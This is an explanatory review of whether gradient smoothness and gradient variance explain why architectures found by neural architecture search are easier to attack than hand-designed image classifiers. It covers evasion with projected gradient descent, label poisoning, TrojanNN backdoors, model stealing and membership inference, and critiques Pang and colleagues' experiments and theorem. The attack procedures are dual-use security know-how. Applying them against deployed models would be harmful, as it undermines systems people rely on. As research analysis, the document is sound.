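# Gradient smoothness and gradient variance as explanations of why some neural network designs are easier to attack

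## The attacks, and what gradient smoothness and gradient variance mean

Gradient smoothness and gradient variance are two properties that affect how easily a neural network trains. In *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021) proposed that they also affect how easily an attacker can make the network fail. Image classifiers with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary pictures can differ a good deal in how often a deliberate, barely visible change to a picture makes them wrong, and some designs consistently do worse than others. If Pang and colleagues are right, the designs that are easiest to attack are the ones that train most easily. Other researchers have argued instead that smoother networks are safer.

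Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers, usually tested on CIFAR-10 (colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) or MNIST (handwritten digits).

### Loss and its two gradients

A classifier computes one score per class for an input $x$, then converts the scores into probabilities. The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the prediction is. With the common cross-entropy loss, $\ell$ is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class $y$. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

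The loss depends on the network's weights $\theta$ and on the input, so it has a derivative with respect to each. The derivative with respect to the weights is the parameter gradient. Training computes it on a few examples at a time and moves the weights a little way against it, which lowers the loss. The derivative with respect to the input is the input gradient. For a CIFAR-10 picture it is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and each number gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up. An attacker leaves the weights alone and moves the picture along the input gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the two activities as one problem:

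$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker picks the change $\delta$ from a set $S$ of permitted changes to make the loss as high as possible. The trainer picks the weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

### Five attacks and three kinds of access

In an evasion attack, the attacker slightly changes an input to a trained network so that the network misclassifies it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong class the network outputs.

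In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the network trained on them is less accurate overall or wrong on particular inputs. Pang and colleagues call this "model poisoning". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls it "data poisoning" and uses "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls the weights themselves.

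A network with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger, such as a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, appears in the input. It then outputs the class that the attacker wants. The attacker has to tamper with the training or the weights, and also with the input.

In functionality stealing, the attacker sends inputs to someone else's network, records the answers and trains a copy on them, without interfering with the network. The copy only has to behave like the original; recovering the original's weights or layout is a separate goal. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a record was in the training data. This works to the extent that the network does better on examples it has trained on than on other examples. The attacker looks for this difference in the confidence of the answer or, if the network returns only a label, in the distance from the input to the nearest decision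 boundary.

An attacker's method depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the architecture and weights, so they can compute the input gradient exactly. A query-based attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. They can estimate the gradient by changing the picture slightly in a random direction, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, comparing the scores, and averaging over many such pairs. Pang and colleagues used 400 queries for each estimate, which covers 200 directions in a 3,072-dimensional space. Square Attack, another query-based method, doesn't use gradients. It changes randomly chosen squares of the picture and keeps the changes that help the attack.

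The remaining method is transfer, in which the attacker creates adversarial examples on a surrogate, a network of the attacker's own, and then tries them on the target. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) classify this as a black-box attack, the usual term for an attack without access to the target's weights. However, their surrogates share the target's training data and architecture, so the attacker knows more than the term suggests. Vassilev and colleagues use an intermediate category, gray-box, for an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

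### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box evasion attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name it climbs: it is descent on the negative of the loss. Starting from the original picture or a random point near it, the attacker repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \ell(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here $\nabla_x \ell$ is the input gradient, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each of its entries, so every colour value moves up or down by the step size $\alpha$. The budget $\varepsilon$ is the furthest any value may end up from where it began. If a step takes a value past that limit, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the limit. Suppose a colour value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection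 returns it to 108.

Some attackers instead limit the overall length of the change, and they divide the gradient by its length rather than taking signs as in the rule above. With either method, the size of the gradient does not affect the step. A gradient a thousand times smaller moves the picture just as far, unless the computer rounds it to zero.

The number of steps matters because the gradient changes as the picture changes. The number of restarts, meaning fresh runs from new random points within the budget, also matters because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues report how much these choices affect accuracy. Their hardened CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of untouched pictures correctly. With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 colour scale, its accuracy was 56.1% under a single step that uses the whole budget, 50.0% under 7 steps of size 2 and 45.8% under 20. On MNIST, where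 colour values run from 0 to 1, they used a budget of 0.3 and steps of 0.01. Accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps from one start and 89.3% under 100 steps from each of 20 starts.

Figures like these are robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. They are upper limits because an input counts as safe whenever the attack fails to find an adversarial example, even if one exists.

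### Gradient masking, adversarial training and AutoAttack

A network sometimes defeats PGD only because its gradients are useless or misleading, even though adversarial examples remain close by. This is called gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how the scale of a network's scores can cause it. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant changes no decisions, because the highest score stays the highest. But the probability of the favoured class then rounds to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD makes no progress. They found a published CIFAR-10 classifier with this problem, where nearly every entry of the input gradients was zero. Dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work again.

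Masking and the fixed step size are both reasons to distrust PGD used alone. Croce and Hein observed that the loss usually levels off after a few steps, whatever the total number, and designed Auto-PGD, a version that adjusts its step size. It starts with a step size of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped increasing. After halving, it resumes from the best point found.

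AutoAttack, a standard test, runs two forms of Auto-PGD with different losses, then FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and finally Square Attack with 5,000 queries. In tests on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers on defences, it lowered robust accuracy by more than 10% from the published figure for 13 of them. When comparing designs, this matters because one that resists PGD may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

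Adversarial training is the defence that has held up best. At each training step, the trainer runs an attack such as PGD against the current network and updates the weights on the resulting adversarial examples. This approximately solves the min-max problem above. The attack used in training has to be strong. Mądry and colleagues found that, with a large budget, networks trained on single-step examples had no robustness to PGD. The design of the network matters too. Their smallest networks learned ordinary classification well enough, but gave the same class for every picture when trained against PGD.

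### Searched networks, cells and skip connections

Much of the argument about smoothness concerns networks designed by neural architecture search (NAS), which automates the choice of layers and the connections between them. Most of the methods in Pang and colleagues' study search for a cell, a small graph whose connections represent operations such as a 3 by 3 convolution or pooling. These methods then build the network by repeating that cell in a fixed arrangement.

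Training every candidate network to completion would take far too much computation. A widely used method called DARTS avoids this by putting all the candidate operations on every connection at once and giving each operation a mixing weight. Gradient descent adjusts the mixing weights along with the network's ordinary weights, and at the end each connection keeps the operation with the largest mixing weight. One candidate operation is the skip connection, which carries its input past a layer unchanged. Designers introduced skip connections so that gradients could travel back through deep networks during training.

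According to Pang and colleagues, the search favours trainable designs, meaning those whose loss falls quickly early on, because it judges candidates long before they finish training. They suspect that this preference leads to designs with smooth losses and steady gradients, and that these properties make the designs easier to attack.

### What "smooth" and "variance" can refer to

A function $f$ is $L$-smooth if, for any two points $a$ and $b$,

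$$\|\nabla f(a) - \nabla f(b)\| \le L\,\|a-b\|$$

A small $L$ means that the gradient changes slowly from point to point. $L$ measures parameter smoothness when the points are settings of the weights, and input smoothness when they are inputs. Parameter smoothness makes the model easier to train, while input smoothness is directly relevant to evasion.

Nobody measures $L$ itself on a real network. Common building blocks put kinks in the loss where the gradient jumps, so strictly no finite $L$ exists, and researchers use stand-ins. Mok, Na and colleagues (2021), in *AdvRush*, a search method built on DARTS, use the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. This eigenvalue is the sharpest curvature at a given picture. Pang and colleagues plotted the loss along two random directions and judged the contours by eye. This is weak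 evidence about attacks, because an attacker does not move in random directions, and two directions show little of the loss in a 3,072-dimensional input space.

Gradient size, the norm of the input gradient, is different from smoothness. It measures how fast the loss rises to first order, meaning as long as the slope stays the same. A loss that rises in a steep straight line has a large gradient but is perfectly smooth, with $L = 0$. The loss is also perfectly smooth around an image where masking has flattened the gradient to zero.

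By gradient variance Pang and colleagues mean the spread of the parameter gradient from one random draw of training data to another:

$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\|g - \mathbb{E}[g]\|_2^2\big]$$

where $g$ is the stochastic gradient, the one that training computes from a few examples. The variance is its expected squared distance from its mean. When it is low, a handful of examples gives nearly the same direction as the whole training set, and training goes steadily. An attacker who works on a single picture takes no such average, so any link from this quantity to evasion has to be indirect.

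Zou and colleagues use variance in yet another sense, to mean the local variability of the input gradient. They add small random noise to one picture, recompute the input gradient many times and take the variance. To measure variation in direction alone, they rescale every gradient to length 1 and average $1 - \cos\phi$, where $\phi$ is the angle between a gradient and the mean direction. The result is zero when all the gradients point the same way. They treat the plain variance as a measure of size, but it also rises when the gradient changes direction without getting longer.

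A network with one weight shows how loosely these quantities are related. If it predicts $wx$ and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx-y)^2$, the parameter gradient is $x(wx-y)$ and the input gradient is $w(wx-y)$. The smoothness constant is $x^2$ for the weight and $w^2$ for the input.

| Weight, input, target | Loss | Parameter gradient | Input gradient | L for the weight | L for the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
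| w = 1, x = 1, y = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w = 10, x = 0.1, y = 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | 100 |
| w = 10, x = 0.1, y = 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

The top and middle rows differ only in their units. In the middle row, the input is ten times smaller and the weight ten times larger, so the prediction is the same, but the loss is a hundred times smoother in the weight and a hundred times less smooth in the input. Pang and colleagues give a proof that parameter smoothness carries over to the input, but it assumes normalised weight matrices, which rules out this kind of rescaling. In the bottom row, the target is closer to the prediction, so the input gradient falls from 10 to 1, while both smoothness constants stay the same.

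With $w$ still at 10, two training examples with $x = 0.1$ and target 0 both have a parameter gradient of 0.1, so the variance across examples is zero. If one target is changed to 2, that example's gradient becomes −0.1 and the variance rises to 0.01. Both smoothness constants stay the same, and each input gradient still has size 10. In the units of the top row, the same pair would give a variance of 1. A large difference in variance between two designs may therefore be partly a difference in scale.

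Local variability can also differ between equally smooth surfaces. If noise shifts $x$ by 0.05 up or down, the input gradient in the middle row becomes 15 or 5, so its size varies but its direction stays the same. In the bottom row it becomes 6 or −4, and an attacker who relied on the sign would step in the wrong direction half the time. The surface is equally curved in both rows, but the direction is unreliable in the bottom row because the gradient there is small.

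### Three answers

Pang and colleagues hold that smooth networks are easier to attack because the gradient at one point on a smooth loss still indicates a good direction for the next step. Mok and colleagues hold that networks with a smooth input loss are safer because low curvature limits how much the loss can rise within the perturbation budget. Zou and colleagues' account supports a third view, that smooth and stable gradients affect how easily an attack finds adversarial examples, but not whether they exist.

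## Searched and hand-designed networks compared under five attacks

Pang and colleagues base their view mainly on one comparison. They trained ten networks found by search methods and seven designed by people, ran the same five attacks on both groups, and found the searched networks easier to attack in almost every case. They explained the difference with an earlier account of why search methods select the designs they do.

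### Why search favours wide, shallow cells

That account comes from *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Shu, Wang and Cai, 2019). DARTS judges candidates before they finish training, and so does AmoebaNet, an evolutionary method that trains each one for only a few passes through the data. Under both methods, a candidate whose loss falls quickly gets a good score, whether or not it would be the most accurate after full training.

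Shu and colleagues drew the cells from five well-known methods as graphs and measured their depth and width. Depth is the number of connections on the longest path from the cell's inputs to its output. Width is the total width of the intermediate nodes that connect directly to the inputs, and a node counts only in part if some of its connections come from other intermediate nodes. If every node has width $c$, the DARTS cell has a width of $3.5c$ and a depth of 3. The widest and shallowest possible cell with that many nodes has a width of $4c$ and a depth of 2, and the five cells tended towards this wide, shallow shape.

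They then randomly rewired each cell's connections, keeping its operations the same, and trained the originals and the variants on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The original DARTS cell trained fastest and most steadily. The narrower and deeper a variant was, the more slowly it trained. At ten times the usual learning rate, one of the narrow variants failed to learn at all. At a tenth of the usual rate, the differences were minor.

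A standard result on stochastic gradient descent suggests why. With a constant learning rate $\gamma$ below $1/L$, after $N$ steps,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(w_R)\|^2 \le \frac{2\,(f(w_0)-f^*)}{N\gamma} + L\sigma^2\gamma$$

Here $f$ is the loss, $w_0$ is the starting weights, $f^*$ is the lowest possible loss, and $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the gradient variance. $w_R$ is chosen at random from the weights that training passed through. A smaller left side means training has come closer to a point where the loss is flat. More steps shrink the fraction but don't change $L\sigma^2\gamma$, so a network with a smooth loss or a low gradient variance can get closer to such a point. A small $L$ also permits a larger learning rate.

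Shu and colleagues plotted the loss and the gradient variance around the trained weights and found that the wide, shallow cells had a smoother loss and lower variance. They also proved a version of this for simplified cells with only linear operations. In their widest cell, every weight matrix acts directly on the input, while in the narrowest cell each matrix acts on the output of the one before. Their limit on $L$ for a given matrix in the narrow cell is the limit for the wide cell multiplied by the largest eigenvalue of each preceding matrix. With three preceding matrices, the narrow cell's limit is 3.4 times the wide cell's if these eigenvalues are all 1.5, but only about half of it if they are all 0.8. The result therefore favours wide cells only when most of these eigenvalues exceed 1.

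Shu and colleagues' findings give the security argument only limited support. They compared searched cells with rewired versions, never with hand-designed networks, and they ran no attacks. They also looked at the loss only as a function of the weights. When they kept the connections and drew new operations at random, the networks trained almost exactly as fast, so the effect came from the wiring. This is evidence against skip connections as a reason for fast training, since they are one of the operations. For their claim about skip connections, Pang and colleagues relied on Wang and colleagues (2021), who found that the mixing weight for skip connections often ends up larger than the others. Fast training also did not guarantee a better network, since for every method except AmoebaNet, some of the rewired variants were more accurate than the original.

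The searched cells in Pang and colleagues' own study vary in shape and in number of skip connections. Pang and colleagues report an average depth of 2.8 and an average width of $3.3c$ for nine cells, and describe most of them as wide and shallow. But the DrNAS and PDARTS cells have a depth of 4 and a width of only $2c$. Pang and colleagues also describe an overuse of skip connections, although four of the nine cells contain just one. The SNAS cell has the most, with four.

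### The seventeen networks

Besides those nine, the searched group includes one network sampled at random from the space of designs that the methods search, which Pang and colleagues call Random. The hand-designed group is BiT, DenseNet, DLA, ResNet, ResNeXt, VGG and WideResNet. All seventeen networks trained for 600 passes through the data in batches of 96, with a learning rate that started at 0.025 and declined gradually. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet32, a 60-class subset of the ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

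The table gives each group's accuracy on ordinary pictures as a range, with the average calculated from Pang and colleagues' figures in brackets.

| Dataset | Hand-designed networks | Searched networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1–96.8% (96.4%) | 96.7–97.2% (96.9%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.9–81.0% (79.2%) | 77.4–81.7% (79.7%) |
| ImageNet32 | 62.3–73.9% (69.6%) | 72.2–76.8% (74.9%) |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the searched and hand-designed networks have similar average accuracy, so accuracy is unlikely to explain much of any difference in vulnerability. On ImageNet32, the searched networks are more accurate by over five percentage points on average, which makes a difference in vulnerability harder to interpret.

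### Evasion

Pang and colleagues ran targeted PGD on 1,000 test images from each dataset. In the easy case, the attack targeted the class the network ranked second for each image and took at most 3 steps. In the hard case, it targeted the class ranked last and took at most 7 steps. Both cases used a perturbation limit of 8 on the 0–255 colour scale, a step size of 2 and five restarts.

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded against the searched networks more than 90% of the time in the easy case and more than 75% in the hard case. In the *Artifact Appendix*, a guide to rerunning their code, Pang and colleagues report that success rates on CIFAR-10 were about 10 percentage points (±4) higher against searched networks than against hand-designed ones. The searched networks also resembled each other more than the hand-designed ones, though they varied more on CIFAR-100. Pang and colleagues cite a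 concurrent workshop paper by Devaguptapu and colleagues (2021) that also found searched networks more vulnerable to evasion.

They repeated the CIFAR-10 attack without a target class and with budgets from 3 to 12. The hand-designed networks did better at every budget, but the gap narrowed as the budget grew, because the attack's success rate approached 100% on both groups.

Pang and colleagues also counted how many networks the attack succeeded against for each picture, using a budget of 4 in the hard case. It succeeded against seven searched networks for more than 300 of the 1,000 pictures, compared with fewer than 10 pictures for seven hand-designed networks. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the study included only seven hand-designed networks but more than seven searched ones. Pang and colleagues reasonably take the overlap as a hint of a common cause. But the searched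 networks also share a set of operations and a way of stacking cells, so the cause need not be smoothness.

They also ran NES, a query-based attack that estimates gradients. In the hard case, it was much weaker than PGD, succeeding at most about 30% of the time. The searched networks again did worse than the hand-designed ones, most clearly in the hard case.

### The other four attacks

To test poisoning, Pang and colleagues replaced up to 40% of the training labels with random ones and measured how much accuracy the networks lost on clean test pictures. This label noise is cruder than an attack in which someone chooses which examples to corrupt. The searched networks lost more accuracy than the hand-designed ones. The difference was 4 percentage points on CIFAR-100 with 20% of the labels corrupted, and it grew with the amount of corruption.

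The *Artifact Appendix* contradicts the paper, listing an accuracy drop on CIFAR-10 about 5 points *lower* for searched networks than for hand-designed ones, although it cites the same plot. The code's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, repeats this claim. The error is probably in the appendix, because the paper discusses the larger drop at length and bases an explanation on it. The discrepancy matters to anyone who reruns the code and checks the results against the appendix.

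The backdoor attack was TrojanNN, which optimises the trigger together with the network's weights so that the trigger strongly activates a few chosen neurons. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked nearly 100% of the time on most searched networks, and they lost less than 3 points of ordinary accuracy. Pang and colleagues put the difference between searched and hand-designed networks at about 2 points in success rate and 1 point in lost accuracy, each give or take 1. The plotted success rates are above roughly 90% for both groups on all three datasets, which left little room for a difference in success. The groups differed more in success rate when the attack targeted one neuron than when it targeted four.

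In functionality stealing, the attacker trained a copy of the network on its answers to up to 16,000 queries. Pang and colleagues scored the copy by the cross-entropy between its predictions and the original's, where lower means a closer match. When the copy had the same architecture as the original, copies of searched networks scored lower on all three datasets, by about 0.3 on CIFAR-10. They also tried mixed pairs on CIFAR-10 with 8,000 queries:

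| Architecture of the copy | ResNet attacked | DenseNet attacked | DARTS attacked | ENAS attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 1.286 | 1.288 | 1.272 | 1.259 |
| DenseNet | 1.509 | 1.245 | 1.115 | 1.050 |
| DARTS | 1.377 | 1.231 | 1.172 | 1.115 |
| ENAS | 1.455 | 1.381 | 1.125 | 1.151 |

In each row, both searched networks were easier to copy than both hand-designed ones, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the copy's architecture. The scores spanned 0.46 with a DenseNet copy but were nearly equal with a ResNet copy, differing by less than 0.03.

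For membership inference, Pang and colleagues ran the label-only attack on 1,000 training pictures and 1,000 test pictures. They measured its success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the attack rates a random training picture as more likely to come from the training set than a random test picture. Guessing gives 0.5. The attack scored about 0.04 higher on searched networks than on hand-designed ones for CIFAR-10, and more than 0.05 higher for CIFAR-100, where its scores on the hand-designed networks stayed close to 0.5. The attack was weak even on searched networks, scoring 0.562 on DARTS for CIFAR-10, for example. With this many pictures, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.013 for one network, so the group averages are more reliable than the ranking of individual designs.

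ImageNet32 is an exception, though it is unclear in what way. Pang and colleagues write that the hand-designed networks "seem more vulnerable" there and suggest that networks overfit harder datasets more. Because that explanation compares datasets, they may mean only that the hand-designed networks no longer scored close to 0.5. Or they may mean that the hand-designed networks did worse than the searched ones, in which case the general pattern does not hold for this attack on this dataset.

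Random, the sampled network, differed from the other searched networks under both the backdoor and the membership attack. Pang and colleagues argue from this that the vulnerability comes from what the search selects for, since Random comes from the same search space but was not selected for early performance. Random is the best control in the study, but it is a single network from a huge space of designs and could be unusual for many reasons.

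### How they measured smoothness and variance

To judge smoothness, Pang and colleagues show loss contours for two searched networks (DARTS and ENAS) and two hand-designed ones (ResNet and DenseNet), and report similar patterns for the other networks. The searched networks had flatter contours both when the weights changed and when the input changed.

Details in the *Artifact Appendix* weaken the contour plots as evidence. The plots over the weights vary only the weights of the first convolutional layer, along two random directions in which every entry is +1 or −1. The same step is a smaller relative change for a network with larger first-layer weights, so that network can look flatter just because of scale. For the plots over the input, the appendix describes a grid that runs to 0.2 in each direction. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that is more than six times the PGD attack's perturbation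 limit, so most of the plot shows inputs the attacker was not allowed to use.

The figures for gradient variance are firmer, at least for untrained networks. Before training, the searched networks' variance was less than a hundredth of the hand-designed networks'. This fits the trainability explanation well as a description of how training begins, but an attacker faces the trained network. During training, the searched networks' variance grew while the hand-designed networks' stayed about the same, so the gap must have narrowed. Pang and colleagues plot the variance after training but don't state the size of the remaining gap.

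The appendix also says the searched networks' variance is lower by "around 2.2 (±0.5)", but doesn't specify whether this is before or after training. The plot it refers to has a logarithmic scale, on which 2.2 would mean a factor of about 160. That matches the description of the networks at initialisation, so this is probably the gap before training again. It would be a mistake to quote it as the difference between the networks that Pang and colleagues attacked.

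Differences in scale may also account for part of the gap, as in the one-weight example. Pang and colleagues don't correct for them by dividing the variance by the size of the average gradient. They also give no parameter counts, though the variance tends to rise with the number of weights because it adds up squared deviations over all of them. The searched networks in Shu and colleagues' tests had between 3 and 5 million weights, but without figures for the hand-designed networks here, nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to network size.

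### Fast attacks and vulnerable networks

The PGD results have another problem, which is directly relevant to the disagreement about smoothness. Three steps of 2 can change a colour value by at most 6, so in the easy case an attack starting from the original picture could not reach the edge of the budget. If PGD needs three steps to fool one network and five to fool another, the second network looks safer under this test, even though both have an adversarial example within the same budget. The success rates therefore depend both on whether adversarial examples exist and on how quickly PGD finds them.

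If smooth losses only speed up the attack's search, as in the third view, their effect would be largest in a test with so few steps. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, going from 7 steps to 20 lowered robust accuracy by about 4 points. A drop of that size in the hand-designed networks alone would close nearly half of the 10-point gap. This is only a rough guide, since none of the networks in the main comparison were adversarially trained.

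The query-based attack, NES, doesn't rule out the possibility that the hand-designed networks have gradients that mislead PGD. NES also climbs an estimated gradient, so such gradients would mislead it too. A fairer test would run PGD until its success rate stops rising and add an attack that doesn't use gradients, such as Square Attack. If the gap remained under both, that would be good evidence that more of the searched networks' inputs have adversarial examples nearby. Pang and colleagues ran neither test, so their evasion results fit their own view and the third view about equally well.

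### Other differences between the groups

Even if the searched networks are more vulnerable in the stronger sense, the comparison can't show that smoothness or gradient variance is the reason. Pang and colleagues compare two groups of networks, but they don't report whether individual networks with lower variance or a flatter loss have higher attack success rates. Any other difference between the groups could also explain the difference in vulnerability, and they differ in their operations, how their cells stack, possibly their size, and, on ImageNet32, their accuracy. The shared training recipe may also affect the two groups differently. It is close to the one that Shu and colleagues used for searched networks, with the same starting learning rate and number of passes, and a recipe that suits one group may leave the other with different margins around its training examples.

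Comparisons within the groups would be more informative. WideResNet is a hand-designed, wider and shallower version of ResNet, so the trainability explanation suggests that it should be easier to attack than ResNet. Pang and colleagues do not discuss this pair. Skip connections alone can't distinguish the groups, because ResNet has them and DenseNet connects all its layers through them. The paper's plot of gradient variance leaves out Random. If Random is harder to attack than the other searched networks but has an equally low variance, that would count against the explanation.

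One of their experiments does allow a comparison among the searched networks, but the result is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. They adversarially trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them again with untargeted PGD. DARTS, which has three skip connections in a fairly wide cell, was now about as accurate and robust as the hand-designed networks. DrNAS was less accurate and less robust, although its cell is deeper and narrower and has only one skip connection. Pang and colleagues suggest that other features matter under adversarial training, such as the density of connections and the number of convolutions. That may well be right, but those features also varied in the main comparison.

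The paper appeared at USENIX Security in 2022 with the same results as the 2021 preprint. Its accompanying files include the trained networks and a script that computes gradient variance. Readers can use these to calculate the size of the gap after training and the missing network-by-network correlations, though the developers no longer maintain the code.

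## What the mathematics predicts

Smoothness can help an attacker and protect a network at the same time, because both effects follow from one inequality. Let $J$ be the loss that the attacker wants to raise, $g$ its gradient at the picture $x$, and suppose $J$ is $L$-smooth in the input. Then for any change $d$,

$$|J(x+d)-J(x)-g\cdot d|\;\le\;\tfrac{L}{2}\,\|d\|^2$$

The term $g\cdot d$ is a linear estimate of the change in loss. Between $x$ and $x+d$, the gradient differs from $g$ by at most $L$ times the distance from $x$, and integrating this bound along the path gives the right-hand side. Lengths are Euclidean except in discussions of per-value budgets.

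### Two sides of one inequality

An attacker who takes a step of length $\eta$ along the gradient raises the loss by at least $\eta\|g\|-L\eta^2/2$. This bound is positive for every step shorter than $2\|g\|/L$, so a smoother loss, with a smaller $L$, is guaranteed to rise over longer steps. Pang and colleagues rely on this lower bound when they argue that the gradient of a smooth loss gives an effective attack direction. They connect it to a tradeoff that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described in 2015, in which nearly linear networks train easily but nonlinear ones resist attack better.

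Mok and colleagues rely on an upper bound. A change to the input of size at most $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by at most $\varepsilon\|g\|+L\varepsilon^2/2$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and $L$ bounds how fast that gradient changes. A small $L$ therefore limits how much an attack can raise the loss.

Together, the two bounds place the worst-case rise between $\varepsilon\|g\|-L\varepsilon^2/2$ and $\varepsilon\|g\|+L\varepsilon^2/2$. Lowering $L$ narrows this range from both ends but leaves its midpoint, $\varepsilon\|g\|$, unchanged. Greater smoothness therefore makes the damage more predictable, but the amount of damage still depends largely on the gradient size. So whether smoothing makes a network safer or easier to attack also depends on what happens to the gradient size.

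Three imaginary networks show how much these quantities can differ. The budget is 0.1. Networks A and C have linear losses, with gradient sizes 2 and 0.5. Network B also has gradient size 0.5, but its loss has curvature 40 in a direction perpendicular to the gradient. If $a$ is the distance moved along B's gradient and $b$ the distance moved in the curved direction, B's loss rises by $0.5a+20b^2$. Within the budget, the rise is largest at $a=0.0125$ and $b\approx0.099$. The last two columns show the results of PGD with steps of 0.025, starting 0.002 away from the picture in the curved direction.

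| Network | Gradient size | L | Largest possible rise | One full-length gradient step | 3 PGD steps | 10 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| B | 0.5 | 40 | 0.203 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.195 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.050 |

A is perfectly smooth and B is sharply curved, but they are about equally vulnerable. C is as smooth as A but four times safer.

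B's loss is shaped like a trough with a gently sloping floor and steep walls. If an attack starts exactly at the bottom, the gradient has no component towards the walls, so the loss never rises by more than 0.050, however many steps the attack takes. From the slightly displaced start, the attack climbs a wall, slowly at first. If a rise of 0.12 is enough to change the predicted class, A fails after three steps and B after five. B would therefore pass a three-step test like Pang and colleagues' easy case but fail a ten-step test.

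Pang and colleagues' main experiments limit the change to each colour value rather than the overall length of the change. If every value in a CIFAR-10 picture moves by 8/255, the change has a Euclidean length of 1.74, and the curvature term $L\|d\|^2/2$ is about $1.5L$. Curvature can therefore matter substantially at that distance, even when it is negligible very close to the original picture.

### Does parameter smoothness imply input smoothness?

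Pang and colleagues use a theorem to get from trainability, which concerns the weights, to a conclusion about inputs. They state that if the loss is $L$-smooth in the weights and every layer's weight matrix is normalised, then the loss is $L/\sqrt{n}$-smooth in the input, where $n$ is the number of input values. On CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55, so the loss would be about 55 times smoother in the input than in the weights. The theorem is false as stated, and its proof contains two separate errors.

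The proof separates out the first layer and writes the loss as $\varphi(Ax+b)$, where $A$ is the layer's weight matrix and $b$ is its bias, the constants added to the outputs. The gradient of the loss with respect to $b$ is then $\nabla\varphi$, and the input gradient is $A^\top\nabla\varphi$. Pang and colleagues claim that $\|\nabla\varphi\|\le L$. But $L$ limits how fast a gradient changes, not how large it is. Network A, for example, has $L=0$ and a gradient of size 2. The rest of the proof relies on this mistaken claim and ends with a bound on the size of the input gradient, but the theorem needs a bound on its change. If that bound were correct, it would count against their explanation, because a network with a small $L$ would have a small input gradient, and an attacker could raise its loss only slightly to first order.

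The other error concerns the normalisation, which gives each row of $A$ a Euclidean length of 1. Pang and colleagues claim that the absolute values in such a row add up to at most $1/\sqrt{n}$. The square of that sum equals the sum of the squared entries, which is 1, plus cross terms that are never negative, so the sum is at least 1. It is largest, at $\sqrt{n}$, when all the entries have the same size. For a fully connected layer on CIFAR-10, the claimed maximum is 0.018, but the sum actually lies between 1 and 55.

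A single unit with squared loss $\tfrac12(a\cdot x+b-y)^2$ is a counterexample to the theorem. If $a$ has length 1 and the inputs have length at most 1, the largest curvature in the parameters is $\|x\|^2+1$, which is at most 2. With 3,072 input values, the theorem would then limit the input curvature to 0.036, but the input curvature along $a$ is exactly 1.

A weaker result does hold if every unit in the first layer has its own bias. Moving the input from $x$ to $x'$ changes the layer's output by $A(x'-x)$, and changing the bias by that same amount would have an identical effect on the loss. Smoothness in the bias therefore carries over to the input. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the bias, the input Hessian is $A^\top HA$, which gives

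$$L_{\text{input}}\;\le\;\|A\|_2^2\,L$$

Here $\|A\|_2$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which $A$ stretches any input. Even when every row has length 1, the norm depends on the angles between the rows. With 64 units, $\|A\|_2^2$ is 1 if the rows are all perpendicular and 64 if they are identical.

The layer's weights tighten the bound further, because a change in the weights affects the output in proportion to the length of the input. Counting weights and biases together divides the factor by $1+\|x\|^2$. For a picture whose 3,072 values are all near 0.5, $\|x\|^2$ is about 770. Parameter smoothness would therefore strongly constrain input curvature in a network of this kind, which makes the theorem's general idea more reasonable than its proof.

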